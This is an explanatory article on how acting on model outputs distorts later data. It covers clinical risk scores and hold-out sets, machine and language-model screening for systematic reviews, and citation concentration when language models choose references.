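Acting on risk scores can also make a better model look worse. Liley, Emerson and colleagues proved that each new model in a series can be better than the last when nobody acts on the scores, yet perform no better, or even worse, when doctors do. A hospital that judged the models by their performance in use might reject a real improvement.

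These results come from mathematics and invented examples, with no hospital data. The analysis of settling and swinging assumes that each model learns the current risk perfectly from the latest round alone, that every round starts with new patients, and that doctors always respond to a given score in the same way. SPARRA differs because most of its patients stay the same from year to year and GPs make their own decisions. More than a decade also separates version 3 from its replacement, and Public Health Scotland plans to use version 4 without regular retraining, so any loop would run very slowly.

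### Predictions that make themselves true

The theory also assumes that acting on a high score lowers the risk. But a GP who takes a closer look at a high-scoring patient may find something that needs hospital treatment. The next model would then give such patients even higher scores, and more of them would get a closer look. Their scores would keep rising instead of swinging back.

This can do serious harm when the score leads doctors to withhold treatment. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025), van Amsterdam and colleagues show that a model can harm patients and still predict accurately after doctors start using it. Suppose doctors have always given a demanding treatment to two types of cancer patient, 100 of each. With it, 60 patients of type A and 40 of type B survive for two years. A model learns these rates, and doctors decide to spare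 patients the treatment if their predicted chance of survival is below 50%. Without it, only 20 patients of type B survive.

| | Type A survivors | Type B survivors | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before doctors use the model | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.60 |
| After doctors use the model | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.71 |

Twenty more people die, yet the AUC goes up because the two types are now easier to tell apart. Comparing predicted with actual survival would show a change, since the model predicted 40% for type B and only 20% survived. But a developer could easily conclude that the model had simply overestimated survival. Retraining would lower the prediction to 20%, making it look more justified to withhold the treatment. Later records would contain no treated patients of type B, so models trained on them could not be used to detect the mistake.

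### Simulations with intensive care records

A score can also change the diagnosis a doctor records, even if the patient's health stays the same. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, took real intensive care records from the MIMIC-IV collection and simulated how clinicians responded to a model and how its developers updated it. When clinicians always adopted the model's label, the false positive rate (the share of healthy people whom the model flags as ill) rose with each update. The researchers also varied how much clinicians trusted the model, and tried to limit the damage by discarding records that were likely to be mislabelled.

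An example shows why the errors build up. Suppose a first model learns from correct labels and flags 80% of ill patients and 5% of healthy ones. Clinicians then record every flagged patient as ill and everyone else as healthy. A second model learns from those records and reproduces them with the same error rates. It flags 80% of the patients the first model would have flagged and 5% of the others, whether or not they are ill.

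| Model | Ill patients flagged | Healthy patients flagged |
|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 5% |
| Second | 65% | 8.8% |
| Third | 54% | 11.6% |
| Fourth | 45% | 13.7% |

Both columns approach 20%, at which point a flag has nothing to do with illness. Yet a developer who tested each later model on records from the round before would find a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 5% every time, because the test labels contain the same errors as the training labels. (A model that drafts clinical notes could copy its mistakes into the record in a similar way.)

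AUC can also fail to show the damage. If wrong labels raise every score by ten points, the ranking of patients stays the same, and so does the AUC, but more of the healthy patients score above the cut-off. The false positive rate shows this change if someone independently establishes who is healthy.

In later simulations, reported in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings* (2023), Vaid and colleagues found that models lost 9% to 39% of their specificity (the share of people without the outcome whom a model correctly clears) after a single retraining. They also found that one model can distort the data another learns from. For instance, a warning about kidney injury might lead to treatment that prevents some deaths. A model later trained on the same records to predict deaths would then underestimate how dangerous failing kidneys are. This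 is a hidden feedback loop of the kind Sculley and colleagues described.

Simulations like these can show how fast a model could deteriorate if clinicians followed one stated rule, but real clinicians ignore some alerts, overrule others and order tests that correct the record. The case in the Adam simulation where clinicians trust the model completely is best treated as an upper limit on the rate of deterioration.

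### Leaving some people without a score

A *hold-out set* is a group of people for whom nobody calculates a score. Their doctors treat them as they would without the model, so their records show the risk without the model's influence. Developers retrain on those records alone. In the opening example, a random hold-out set of 50 patients would have about 20 admissions each year. The retrained model would keep giving scores of about 40%, and everyone else would keep their extra care.

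Fifty patients are too few to rely on, though, because there is about a 10% chance that 15 or fewer would need admission. The score would then drop to 30% or below, and the care would stop for everyone. A larger hold-out set makes the new score more reliable but leaves more people without a score. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, define a total loss that includes both effects. They give conditions under which a single best size exists, propose two kinds of algorithm for estimating it, and demonstrate them on a risk score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy.

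As a hypothetical example of the trade-off, take a population of 100,000 in which 10% of people without a score have an emergency. A perfect score would lower that rate to 8%. A score trained on a hold-out set of 2,000 people would lower it to 9%, and one trained on a set of 10,000 would lower it to 8.2%.

| People held out | Emergencies among them | Emergency rate among the rest | Total emergencies |
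|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 200 | 9.0% | 9,020 |
| 5,000 | 500 | 8.4% | 8,480 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 8.2% | 8,380 |
| 20,000 | 2,000 | 8.1% | 8,480 |
| 50,000 | 5,000 | 8.04% | 9,020 |

The best size is 10,000, but anything from 5,000 to 20,000 is nearly as good, so a rough estimate would be enough. The best share of the population falls as the population grows. Under the same assumptions, the best size for the 4.2 million people who have a SPARRA score would be about 65,000, or 1.5%.

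A hold-out set sized to minimize total emergencies may still include too few people from minority groups. A group that makes up 2% of the population would have 200 people in a hold-out set of 10,000, and only about 20 of them would have an emergency. A model can't learn much about a group from 20 cases. Developers could hold out a larger share of that group, but then more of its members would go without a score.

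### The ethical objection

In the example, the 10,000 people held out have 1,000 emergencies, instead of the 820 they would have had with a score. The 180 extra emergencies happen to people who probably don't know that their doctors could have had better information. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) examines whether this is defensible. Three of its five authors had helped to propose hold-out sets, but the paper rejects the method in one of its two case studies.

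The usual defense of randomized trials is that doctors can assign patients by lottery because nobody knows which treatment is better. That defense doesn't apply to a hospital that uses a risk score, because the hospital already believes the score helps. If the score doesn't help, the hospital has no reason to use it or update it.

Chislett and colleagues reply that the alternative is also harmful. Without a hold-out set, the hospital must either keep an ageing model or retrain it on altered records, and either choice may make the score worse for everyone. They also point out that people in the hold-out set can still have any treatment available to others. Their doctors lack only the risk score, which in SPARRA's case is a small part of what a GP considers.

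Asking for volunteers would deal with the lack of consent, but people who volunteer for research tend to differ from those who don't, as they did in the UK Biobank, a large health research cohort. A model retrained on volunteers would be less accurate for groups that rarely volunteer. Even with consent, serious harm would not be acceptable. The other option is to hold out whole hospitals or areas, chosen at random. Patients in the same place would get the same standard of care, but care would depend on where people live, and a few areas may not represent the country.

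| How people enter the hold-out set | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of individuals | Represents the population | No consent, and doctors treat some of their patients with less information |
| Random choice of hospitals or areas | Same care for everyone in one place | No consent, and the areas chosen may be unusual |
| Volunteers | Consent | Unrepresentative, and consent can't justify serious harm |

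Choosing whole areas for the hold-out set also limits two ways the scores could distort its data. GPs have limited time, so if they spend more of it on patients with high scores, they may spend less on patients in the same practice who have no score. The risk in the hold-out set would then be higher than it was before anyone used a model. GPs might also learn from the scores which kinds of patient to worry about and apply that to everyone. Neither effect is likely to be large when the areas are separate. A trial in Wales, mentioned by Chislett and colleagues, is a partial precedent. It gave general practices a score for emergency admissions in stages, in random order, and used the practices still waiting as the comparison.

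Chislett and colleagues conclude that whether a hold-out set is justified depends on the score. They think one could be justified for SPARRA, where the predicted event is up to a year away and GPs respond in many different ways. They reject one for the Epic Sepsis Model, which estimates hospital patients' risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and alerts staff. A patient can die within hours of a missed alert, and the patients are too ill to give proper consent, so they say that holding any of them out would be "a gross violation of widely accepted clinical research ethics".

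Hold-out sets are therefore least acceptable where they would be most useful. If doctors' responses to a score save many lives, the records will change a lot and a model retrained on them will badly underestimate the danger, but nobody can acceptably withhold the score from those patients. A hold-out set is much easier to justify for SPARRA, partly because each GP's response probably matters less.

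### Predicting risk with and without treatment

Another approach is *prediction under interventions*, in which a model estimates a patient's risk under each possible treatment. In the opening example, it would estimate the risk as 40% without extra care and 20% with it. Doctors could then see that the low rate depends on the care, and a retrained model's estimates would give them no reason to withdraw it.

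To learn both numbers, a model needs records of who received which care. Chislett and colleagues argue that most UK health services don't record this in enough detail. It is also hard to tell which decisions a score influenced, since a surgeon may have chosen to operate for several reasons. The patients who received extra care must also be comparable to those who didn't. If doctors give extra care mainly to the patients who worry them most, the care will look less effective than it is.

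If doctors followed the score strictly, even perfect records would have gaps. In year 2 of the opening example, every patient of that type got extra care, so the data for that year can't show what happens without it. A strict cut-off for confirming tests leaves the same kind of gap. A model could learn about untreated patients only from older records or from cases where doctors didn't follow the rule.

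Older records also have a problem, as Liley, Emerson and colleagues point out, because developers can't tell from them why admissions changed. If admissions fall from 400 per 1,000 in one year to 200 in the next, the cause could be extra care or a milder winter. Developers who wrongly credit the winter will retrain the model and repeat the mistake in the example, while those who wrongly credit the care will leave the model alone, and its scores will be too high. Measuring each patient more often during the year could help to separate the two causes, as could even a small random group of patients without scores.

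## Studies screened for systematic reviews

Doctors and guideline writers usually rely on *systematic reviews*, which try to find every study on a question and combine the results, rather than on a single trial or one hospital's records. Software now helps choose the studies for these reviews. A study that the software passes over still exists, unlike the diagnosis of an untested patient. But readers of the review won't know that it is missing, and a model trained on the review's decisions will learn that it was irrelevant.

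Reviewers first write down criteria for including studies, such as which patients, treatments and study designs count. They search several databases with deliberately broad terms, which often produces thousands of records. Ideally, two people then screen each title and abstract independently. Reviewers read the full text of the remaining papers, extract the results of the studies that meet the criteria and, if the studies are similar enough, average the results into a *pooled effect*. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä, 2026) cites estimates that a review takes 67 weeks on average and that a person needs about 89 seconds to screen one paper. At that speed, one person would need about 124 hours to screen 5,000 records.

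Most screening software works on titles and abstracts. As with patients screened for trials, people usually catch what the software wrongly keeps but not what it wrongly rejects. Three kinds of selector are in use:

| Selector | How it works | How it loses a study |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed classifier | Developers train it in advance, and it discards records that score below a threshold | The study scores too low |
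| Reordering software | It retrains as reviewers label records (a form of active learning) and moves likely ones to the front of the queue | Reviewers stop before they reach the study |
| Prompted language model | It gets the review's criteria with each title and abstract, and answers "include" or "exclude" or gives a score | The model answers "exclude" |

### Cochrane's classifier for randomized trials

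Cochrane, which has published more than 8,000 systematic reviews, uses a classifier to recognize randomized trials. About 90% of its reviews aim to include only such trials, so one tool can serve nearly all of them. Thomas, McDonald and colleagues trained the classifier on 280,620 records from the medical database Embase (*Machine learning reduced workload with minimal risk of missing studies*, 2021). Volunteers in the Cochrane Crowd project had labelled each record, and about 7% described randomized trials. The classifier uses only the words and short phrases in the title and abstract.

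Cochrane's search specialists insisted on a recall of at least 99%, even if that saved less work. Thomas and colleagues set the classifier's threshold using 49,025 older records whose full texts other researchers had checked. At that threshold, only 8% of the records the classifier kept were randomized trials, compared with 3% of the whole set. These figures imply that the classifier would save people from screening about 60% of the records.

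The main test used 44,007 randomized trials from published Cochrane reviews. The classifier missed 224 of them, or 0.5%. It was more likely to miss older records. One plausible reason is that its training records all entered the database between 2014 and 2016, while many older abstracts were written before guidelines asked authors to state clearly that a trial was randomized.

The test left out studies with very short titles or abstracts, which removed about a quarter of the 58,283 studies in the reviews. In practice, Cochrane sends such records to people, so the classifier can't reject them. When the test included records with little text, recall dropped to 94%, according to Moberg and Gornitzki (2025), in *Combining search filters for randomized controlled trials with the Cochrane RCT Classifier*.

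Moberg and Gornitzki, who work for a Swedish government agency, ran their own test of the classifier on 1,103 trials from the agency's reports. It missed four, all of which lacked any words about the trial's design in the title and abstract. Database staff had already tagged three of them as randomized trials, but the classifier doesn't use these tags because new records usually don't have them yet.

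The usual alternative is a search filter, a fixed set of search terms for finding trials. One filter missed 14 of the 1,103 trials and another missed 17. The classifier missed fewer trials than either filter but left an average of 34% more records to screen. Using a filter and the classifier together saved the most work but missed the most trials, 17 or 19 depending on the database.

Both tests count only trials that earlier reviewers had found. About 80% of the trials in the Swedish test came from searches that used some kind of filter. Trials with abstracts too vague for the filter to catch are missing from the test, and the classifier would probably have missed them too. True recall may therefore be lower than 99%, much as measured recall is too high when a hospital tests only the patients a model flags.

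### When missed studies change the result

A pooled effect is a weighted average, in which more precise studies usually count for more. If the missed studies would have carried a share *m* of the total weight, leaving them out moves the result by

$$\theta_{\text{found}} - \theta_{\text{all}} = m\,(\theta_{\text{found}} - \theta_{\text{missed}})$$

where each *θ* is the average effect in that set of studies. The shift depends on how many studies are missing and on how different they are from the rest.

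Suppose 20 trials of equal size test a drug for high blood pressure. In 16 recent trials the drug lowers pressure by an average of 5 points, and in four old ones, with different patients, by 1 point. The pooled effect is 4.2 points. A screening tool that finds 18 of the 20 trials has a recall of 90%, whichever two it misses. If it misses two at random, the estimate becomes a little less precise but is still 4.2 on average. If it misses two of the old trials, the estimate rises to 4.6.

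Software that consistently misses one kind of trial doesn't always make a review worse. Trials with vague abstracts, for example, might also be badly run, and if they exaggerate a treatment's benefit, the review could be more accurate without them. But reviewers have to read a trial to judge its quality, and they can't do that if the software has already removed it.

If Cochrane's classifier missed 0.5% of trials, the average review's result would barely change. However, the reviews in the test had only about ten of these trials each, so a review that lost one would typically lose a tenth of them. Some language models have missed half the relevant studies, which could shift the pooled effect by half the difference between the average effect in the studies they found and the average in those they missed.

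### What language models exclude

Much of the detailed evidence on language models comes from reviews in software engineering, not medicine. Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä (2025) built the *SESR-Eval* benchmark from 24 such reviews. It contains 34,528 papers, each with the original reviewers' decision to include or exclude it.

Only 12% of those papers were relevant, which makes accuracy a misleading measure. In a biomedical review discussed in *LLM4SCREENLIT* (Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd, 2025), 172 of 4,496 papers were relevant, and a model that rejected every paper was 96% accurate. In the largest review in the SESR-Eval benchmark, the most accurate model missed 63% of the relevant papers, while another model missed 6%. High recall is not enough either. The smallest model that Huotala and colleagues tested found practically every relevant paper by including almost everything, so it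 would have saved almost no work.

In their 2026 paper, Huotala and colleagues compared eight newer models with seven older ones on 1,726 papers from the benchmark. The table shows some of the results:

| Model | Relevant papers lost | Share of its picks that were relevant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (older) | 36% | 51% |
| GPT-4.1 (older) | 39% | 51% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61% | 67% |
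| Claude Opus 4.7 | 62% | 75% |
| Average of seven older models | 49% | 58% |
| Average of eight newer models | 59% | 64% |

The newer models were mostly stricter, letting through fewer irrelevant papers but also rejecting more relevant ones. On a measure that combines both kinds of error, they were slightly better when every review counted equally and slightly worse when every paper counted equally.

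Language models could still do better at screening. Most of the newer models ran on a low reasoning setting, all of them used a prompt written for the earlier tests, and their developers have since released stronger models. Users can also make a model less strict by asking it to score each paper and lowering the cut-off for inclusion. In the 2025 tests, average recall ranged from 100% at the lowest cut-off to 23% at the highest. But no cut-off gave 95% recall with at least half of the model's picks relevant, which Huotala and colleagues considered the minimum for a useful tool.

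The share of relevant papers lost varied more between reviews than between models, ranging from 18% in one review to 85% in another across the full benchmark. Some criteria, such as where a paper was published, were impossible to judge from an abstract. Huotala and colleagues rewrote the criteria for seven difficult reviews, but this reduced the average loss only from 88% to 83%.

Using a second model as a check may not help much, because the models tended to make the same decisions. Their average agreement was 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Huotala and colleagues point out that this could mean the models are reliable or that they make the same mistakes. Since the models missed about half of the relevant papers, they must share many of their mistakes.

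To find out which papers get lost, Mäntylä, Matsubara and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening*, went through the disagreements between models and researchers in six software engineering reviews. They counted 49 cases of lost evidence:

| Reason | Cases |
|---|---|
| The model misjudged the topic or misapplied a criterion | 14 |
| The model interpreted a key term differently, usually too narrowly | 12 |
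| The abstract left out information needed for the decision | 10 |
| The topic was not the paper's main focus | 5 |
| The instructions combined the criteria wrongly | 4 |
| The researchers had overlooked a relevant paper that a model found | 4 |

The 18 cases from a review of women's participation in open-source software show how such losses can skew a review. Thirteen of them involved key terms or missing information. The models excluded several papers on subjects such as disengagement because their abstracts didn't use words like "participation" or "contribution". The researchers understood from the context that these papers were relevant. Without them, the review would have had less evidence on why people leave such projects. The Cochrane classifier's four misses in the Swedish test were also due to missing words, although that classifier is a much simpler kind of model.

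The models in this analysis were mainly Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini, which are both small and now old. Newer models may handle unexpected wording better. The last row of the table also shows that models can recover evidence that people miss.

### Papers without abstracts

Some papers have no abstract that a model could read. The 24 reviews behind SESR-Eval covered 39,946 papers, but Huotala and colleagues could not retrieve abstracts for 5,418 of them (13.6%) and dropped these from the benchmark. Some abstracts were behind paywalls, and some papers were known only from citations. Two reviews lost about 41% of their papers, while several lost none.

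A real review would still have to screen the dropped papers, 376 of which the original reviewers had included. Hida, Ribeiro and Yahata (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested 12 models on a sample of 100 papers from two software engineering reviews and found that removing the abstract consistently made screening worse. Models therefore probably score higher on the benchmark than they would on a complete set of search results. Sending every record without an abstract to a person, as Cochrane does, would avoid the problem but add some work.

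### Tests on medical reviews

Cochrane reviews have more precise criteria, which should make screening easier. In *AI-Assisted Systematic Review*, Sung, Altahsh and Garrison (2026) repeated the searches from 25 recent Cochrane reviews and had GPT-5 Thinking rank the 144,120 abstracts found. The prompt contained the review's criteria and an abstract from its largest trial. They counted a tool as highly useful if it ranked every study the review had included in the top 500 or the top 15% of abstracts, because people could then skip the rest.

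The model ranked 79% of the main reports of included studies in the top 15%, and 65% of supplementary papers such as protocols and subgroup analyses. But some ranked so low that reviewers would have had to read 89% of the abstracts to reach the last main report and 96% to reach the last supplementary paper. Sung and colleagues could not explain the low rankings.

They also tested the reordering software ASReview on ten of the reviews, starting it with each review's three largest trials as examples. Within the first 500 abstracts per review, only about 6% of the total, it found 373 of the 419 included publications (89%). The test stopped there, so the other 46 might have appeared soon afterwards or near the very end of the queue.

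Other tests have been more favorable. Vivekanantha, Son and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-5 screened titles and abstracts on three orthopedic topics with very high sensitivity, for less than half a cent per abstract. *The Systematic Assessment of GPT 5 versus Expert reviewers (SAGE) study* (Pietrancosta, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5 Pro models screened abstracts about as well as people, but full texts less well.

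These results don't necessarily conflict with the Cochrane test. A tool can do very well on three topics and still rank a few studies near the bottom when tested on 25 topics. The standards also differ. Matching human reviewers is easier than finding every study, because human reviewers sometimes miss studies too.

Neither Sung and colleagues nor Moberg and Gornitzki recalculated any pooled effects without the missed studies, so their results show how many studies a tool might miss but not whether a review would have reached a different conclusion. Researchers could test this without much work by taking published reviews, removing the studies that a tool would have missed and pooling the rest. Repeating the test with the same number of studies removed at random would help separate the effect of systematic misses from the effect of having less data.

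### Past decisions as labels for new tools

In Cochrane's workflow, the classifier's choices already affect its later training. Thomas and colleagues report that the classifier filters out records that are very unlikely to be trials, Cochrane Crowd labels the rest, and those labels help update the classifier. The updated classifier then filters new records. Because all four links of a selection loop are part of a working system, this loop is better documented than most of those in medical care.

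The effect of the loop is less clear. If the classifier rejects trials with vague abstracts, volunteers never label them, and the next version isn't trained on them. But at 99% recall the classifier rejects few trials in any round, and volunteers still label the records with very short abstracts. The published recall figures can't show whether repeated updates make a difference, because search filters and database tags, not an earlier version of the classifier, had narrowed down the original training data. Finding out would require auditing a sample of the records the classifier rejects.

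Other tools reuse screening decisions. *Machine learning for identifying randomised controlled trials when conducting systematic reviews* describes a newer classifier that was trained on the Cochrane Crowd labels and saves more work at a similar recall. In *Machine learning reduced workload for the Cochrane COVID-19 Study Register* (2022), Shemilt, Noel-Storr and colleagues trained a classifier on records that had been included in or excluded from that register.

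AI selections can also reach later models through review updates. Hida and colleagues describe earlier research in which models learned from a review's original screening decisions and then screened 551 new studies for its update. One model, tuned for high recall, found every relevant study and ruled out a third of the total. If software had helped screen studies for the original review, the training labels would have included the software's mistakes.

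Published screening decisions also serve as benchmarks, and mistakes in them can make a worse tool look better. Suppose 100 papers are relevant to a review, but the screening software found only 90, so the published decisions list the other 10 as irrelevant. Tool A later finds 85 of the 90 known papers and 5 of the 10 missed ones. Tool B finds 88 of the known papers and none of the missed ones. Tool A has found more of the relevant papers, 90 to 88, but the benchmark scores Tool B higher because it counts only the known papers.

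| | Relevant papers found | True recall | Recall on the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 90 of 100 | 90% | 94% (85 of 90) |
| Tool B | 88 of 100 | 88% | 98% (88 of 90) |

Tool B scores higher because it misses the same papers as the software that produced the labels. The benchmark even counts tool A's five extra papers as errors. Human reviewers' mistakes cause the same problem, but those mistakes are less likely to favor a particular kind of model. Language models often agree with each other, so labels from one model could easily favor the next.

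For language models, this is still an inference. The labels in SESR-Eval come from human experts' decisions in reviews published between 2017 and 2023. The risk will grow as more reviews use language models for screening, particularly if the published data don't show which decisions a person checked. Recording that would take little effort and would let developers leave unchecked exclusions out of their training data and benchmarks.

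Cochrane already limits some of this reuse for legal reasons. Developers need permission before they train AI on data from its reviews. When Cochrane chose tools for its own study, it excluded developers who did not meet its legal and ethical requirements, for example because their tools trained on content that users uploaded.

### Cochrane's guidance and its platform study

The main guidance on using AI in reviews is RAISE (Responsible AI in Evidence Synthesis). Cochrane advises its authors to follow it, and lets them use AI if they can show that it won't compromise the rigor of the review. A March 2026 update to RAISE sorts uses of AI into five categories. Reviewers can use some outputs directly. They can use others if they test the tool within the review itself and find its performance adequate, for instance comparable to a person's. A person must check the outputs in a third category,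 those in a fourth are suitable only for exploring ideas or as a supplement, and reviewers should not rely on those in the fifth at all.

Testing a screening tool within each review that uses it makes sense because recall varies so much from one review to the next. The test has to include some of the records that the tool rejected in order to measure recall.

Cochrane is also running a *platform study*, a design that lets it add or replace tools partway through. It received 48 proposals in late 2025, and 18 passed a first check of whether the tools were affordable, ready to use and able to help with screening or data extraction. Nine went to an advisory group, which dropped two because they lacked public evaluations and ranked the other seven. The top two, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, entered the study, and the other five are in reserve. Cochrane based these choices on information from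 the developers, not on its own tests. It excluded tools that carry out several tasks in a row without human oversight.

Two teams of review authors are piloting the tools, and more teams will follow. If a tool fails to meet the study's standards, one from the reserve list can replace it. When Cochrane described the selection, it had not yet published the protocol that would set the exact thresholds. It planned interim analyses for mid-2026 and results towards the end of the year.

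## Papers that language models choose to cite

A systematic review applies written criteria to every study it finds, but in most other papers, authors decide what to cite. Some now ask language models to suggest references or to draft the section on earlier work. Readers use citations to find research, and institutions use them to judge it. If models leave out a paper, other authors are less likely to come across it, and later models will be trained on less text about it.

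Citations were very uneven before AI. Well-known papers attract more of them partly because they are already well known, a pattern called the Matthew effect. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models have preferences that don't depend on fame by hiding how well known each paper is.

### Ten citations from thirty papers

The test used 120 real papers on knowledge distillation, a way of training a small model to imitate a larger one. Each had between 50 and 500 citations, so none was famous or obscure. Each prompt listed 30 of the papers, drawn at random, with their real titles and abstracts but invented author names and random years, and without journals or citation counts. The task was to write a short review or an opinion piece citing at most ten of them. Every model answered 120 prompts. The limit of ten forced the models to choose,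 since in trial runs without it they cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers, and their choices looked random.

Alemohammad and colleagues compared each model with random choice from the same 30 papers, using the same number of citations per prompt. Over 120 prompts, a model gives out about 1,200 citations, an average of ten per paper. Random choice would not spread them perfectly evenly. Luck alone would give the twelve most-cited papers, the top tenth, 15.6% of all citations instead of 10%. The eleven models gave their top twelve between 23.3% and 30.2%. The table shows six of them:

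| Model | Share of citations going to the top tenth | Papers it never cited (of 120) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.2% | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 28.3% | 20 |
| GPT-5 | 27.8% | 19 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 27.1% | 11 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 24.3% | 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23.3% | 2 |
| Random choice | 15.6% | 0 |

A typical paper appeared in about 30 prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro's top twelve papers received about 30 citations each, so the model must have cited them nearly every time they appeared.

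The papers with no citations are even harder to put down to luck. In any one prompt, a paper has a 1 in 4 chance of appearing and, under random choice, a 1 in 3 chance of a citation if it does. Its chance of going uncited in all 120 prompts is

$$\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{4}\times\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^{120} \approx 0.00003$$

or about 1 in 34,000. Yet every model left at least two papers uncited, and one left 20.

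The models also tended to cite the same papers. For each model, the researchers measured how far its citation rate for each paper differed from chance. The correlation of these differences averaged 0.77 to 0.83 between models from the same company and 0.63 to 0.70 between models from different companies. In 2.5% of the cases where a paper appeared in a prompt, all eleven models cited it, and in 19% none did. Independent random choices would have produced figures of about 0.0005% and 1%.

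Using several models therefore only partly reduces the concentration of citations. Splitting the prompts equally among all eleven removed 28% of the excess concentration. The best possible mix removed about 45% of the average model's excess, mostly because it dropped the eight models that concentrated citations more. Using only the best single model removed about 40%.

### What the models favored

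The models' preferences depended mainly on the content of the abstracts. GPT-5 mini's preferences followed the titles and abstracts when the researchers changed the author names, years and list positions attached to them. Its preferences also barely changed when other models reworded all 120 titles and abstracts. Names and years accounted for roughly 5% of the variation, most of it from the random surnames.

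The models tended to favor papers about core methods and to neglect applications such as 3D object detection and speech. This may partly reflect relevance, since every prompt gave the topic as knowledge distillation or model compression, and a paper on the central technique arguably belongs in such a review more than a paper on object detection does.

For comparison, eight researchers who knew the field picked papers for 53 of the prompts given to the models. The most-cited tenth of their papers received 18.9% of citations, almost exactly the 18.7% expected by chance with fewer prompts. On those prompts, the models' most-cited tenth received 24.5% to 31.9%. The experts only had to list papers, while the models wrote whole texts, but the models' citations remained concentrated when they were told to produce just a list.

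One expert completed 41 of the 53 prompts, and that expert's choices also looked random on their own. This is a little strange, because someone with steady views about which papers matter should pick some of them repeatedly. The expert may have judged each set of 30 afresh or chosen without much thought, and the data can't show which. Alemohammad and colleagues estimate that any preference the experts shared was at most about 7.5% as strong as the average model's, but that estimate is based on the experts' pooled choices, in which different people's tastes can cancel out.

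The evidence that models share preferences is stronger than the evidence that experts don't. The test covered one topic, set a tight limit on citations, and offered a random set of papers to choose from. It also removed the fame and visibility that make human citation uneven, so it can't show whether models concentrate citations more than people do in practice.

### When model-written papers join the pool

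A second experiment added the models' own reviews and opinion pieces to the pool. It used four OpenAI models and four Google models, leaving out the Claude models because they kept exceeding the limit of ten citations. After each round, 120 model-written papers joined the pool, and the next round's prompts again drew 30 papers at random. By round 11 the pool held 1,440 papers, of which 120 were real.

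| | Before any model-written papers | Round 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Real papers' share of the pool | 100% | 8.3% |
| Average number of real papers in a prompt | 30 | 2.4 |
| Chance that a real paper in a prompt gets a citation | 33% | 63% |
| Citations to real papers per prompt | 9.87 | 1.53 |
| Real papers' share of all citations | 100% | 15.6% |

Real papers lost most of their citations because they became rare. But they still received almost twice as many as their numbers would predict, since random choice would have given them about 8%. (The 15.6% in this table matches the top tenth's share under random choice in the first experiment only by coincidence.)

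A real paper's chance of being cited can rise even if the model's preference for real papers doesn't get stronger. Suppose a model cites ten papers per prompt and always chooses real papers before model-written ones. If the prompt contains 30 real papers, the model cites 33% of them. If it contains 15, the model cites 67%, and if it contains ten or fewer, the model cites them all. Alemohammad and colleagues found signs that real papers compete for citations in this way within single rounds, where some prompts happened to contain more real papers than others. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, each additional real paper lowered the other real papers' chance of being cited by about three percentage points. The effect had the same direction in all eight models but was not statistically significant in two.

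Competition can't fully explain the gap, though. In round 1, when half the pool was real, real papers had almost no advantage over model-written ones. The model-written papers may have gotten worse, which would explain part of the later gap. In round 11, the oldest model-written papers were cited 39.6% of the times they appeared, the next batch 32.8%, and the newest about 28%. The later batches drew on pools that were already mostly model-written, so they may have been vaguer or more repetitive. Some also had later dates than any real paper.

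Models varied widely around the averages. By round 11, one model cited 92% of the real papers it saw, while GPT-4.1 mini showed essentially no preference for them. The top tenth of papers received 31.1% to 40.3% of citations in that round, but even random choice would have given them 29.1%, because there were only about 1,200 citations for 1,440 papers.

The models' output became their later input, but the experiment didn't include a full selection loop because nobody retrained the models and a citation didn't make a paper more likely to appear in later prompts. Adding a search tool that ranks papers by citation count would make cited papers more likely to appear.

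### Models that prefer AI-written abstracts

The advantage of real papers seems to conflict with evidence that models prefer AI-written text. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) had models write abstracts for 100 papers from the full text, with the original abstracts removed. They then showed models the human-written and AI-written abstracts of the same paper, presented as two different papers, and asked which one belonged in a literature review. Models chose GPT-4's abstract 78% of the time, compared with 61% for human raters. For abstracts by the older GPT-3.5, the figures were 60% and 49%.

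The gap between models and people is less certain than these percentages suggest. Only six people rated the abstracts, and they could answer that they had no preference, which lowered the AI versions' share. In the study's earlier version, *AI AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024), people chose GPT-4's abstracts 167 times and the human ones 88 times, and had no preference 24 times. When they had a preference, they picked GPT-4's abstract 65% of the time. *AI AI Bias* called the evidence of bias inconclusive for papers but found clear evidence for product descriptions, where people preferred the human text.

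In *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, Yu (2025) raises the possibility that models simply write clearer abstracts than many researchers do, and suggests comparing AI text with expert human writing. People also seem to value some help from AI. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), 45% of readers preferred a human abstract edited by a model, while the fully human and fully AI-written versions each got 27% to 28%.

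Polished writing that hides weak research can still mislead an AI selector. *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* (2026) describes an experiment by Yang and colleagues on more than 500 unpublished papers. Rewriting the abstracts, discussions and contribution statements raised the papers' scores from AI reviewers, even though the methods and results stayed the same.

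The results most likely appear to conflict because the two experiments varied different things. Laurito and colleagues compared two descriptions of the same research, so only the writing differed. Alemohammad and colleagues compared real research papers with reviews and opinion pieces that models had written from abstracts, without any new experiments. A model could favor AI-written prose and still find more to cite in real research. The rewording test doesn't resolve the conflict, because it reworded every abstract, so the models never chose between human-written and AI-written text. A better test would reword only half of the abstracts in each prompt. The models also differ in age, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are several generations old.

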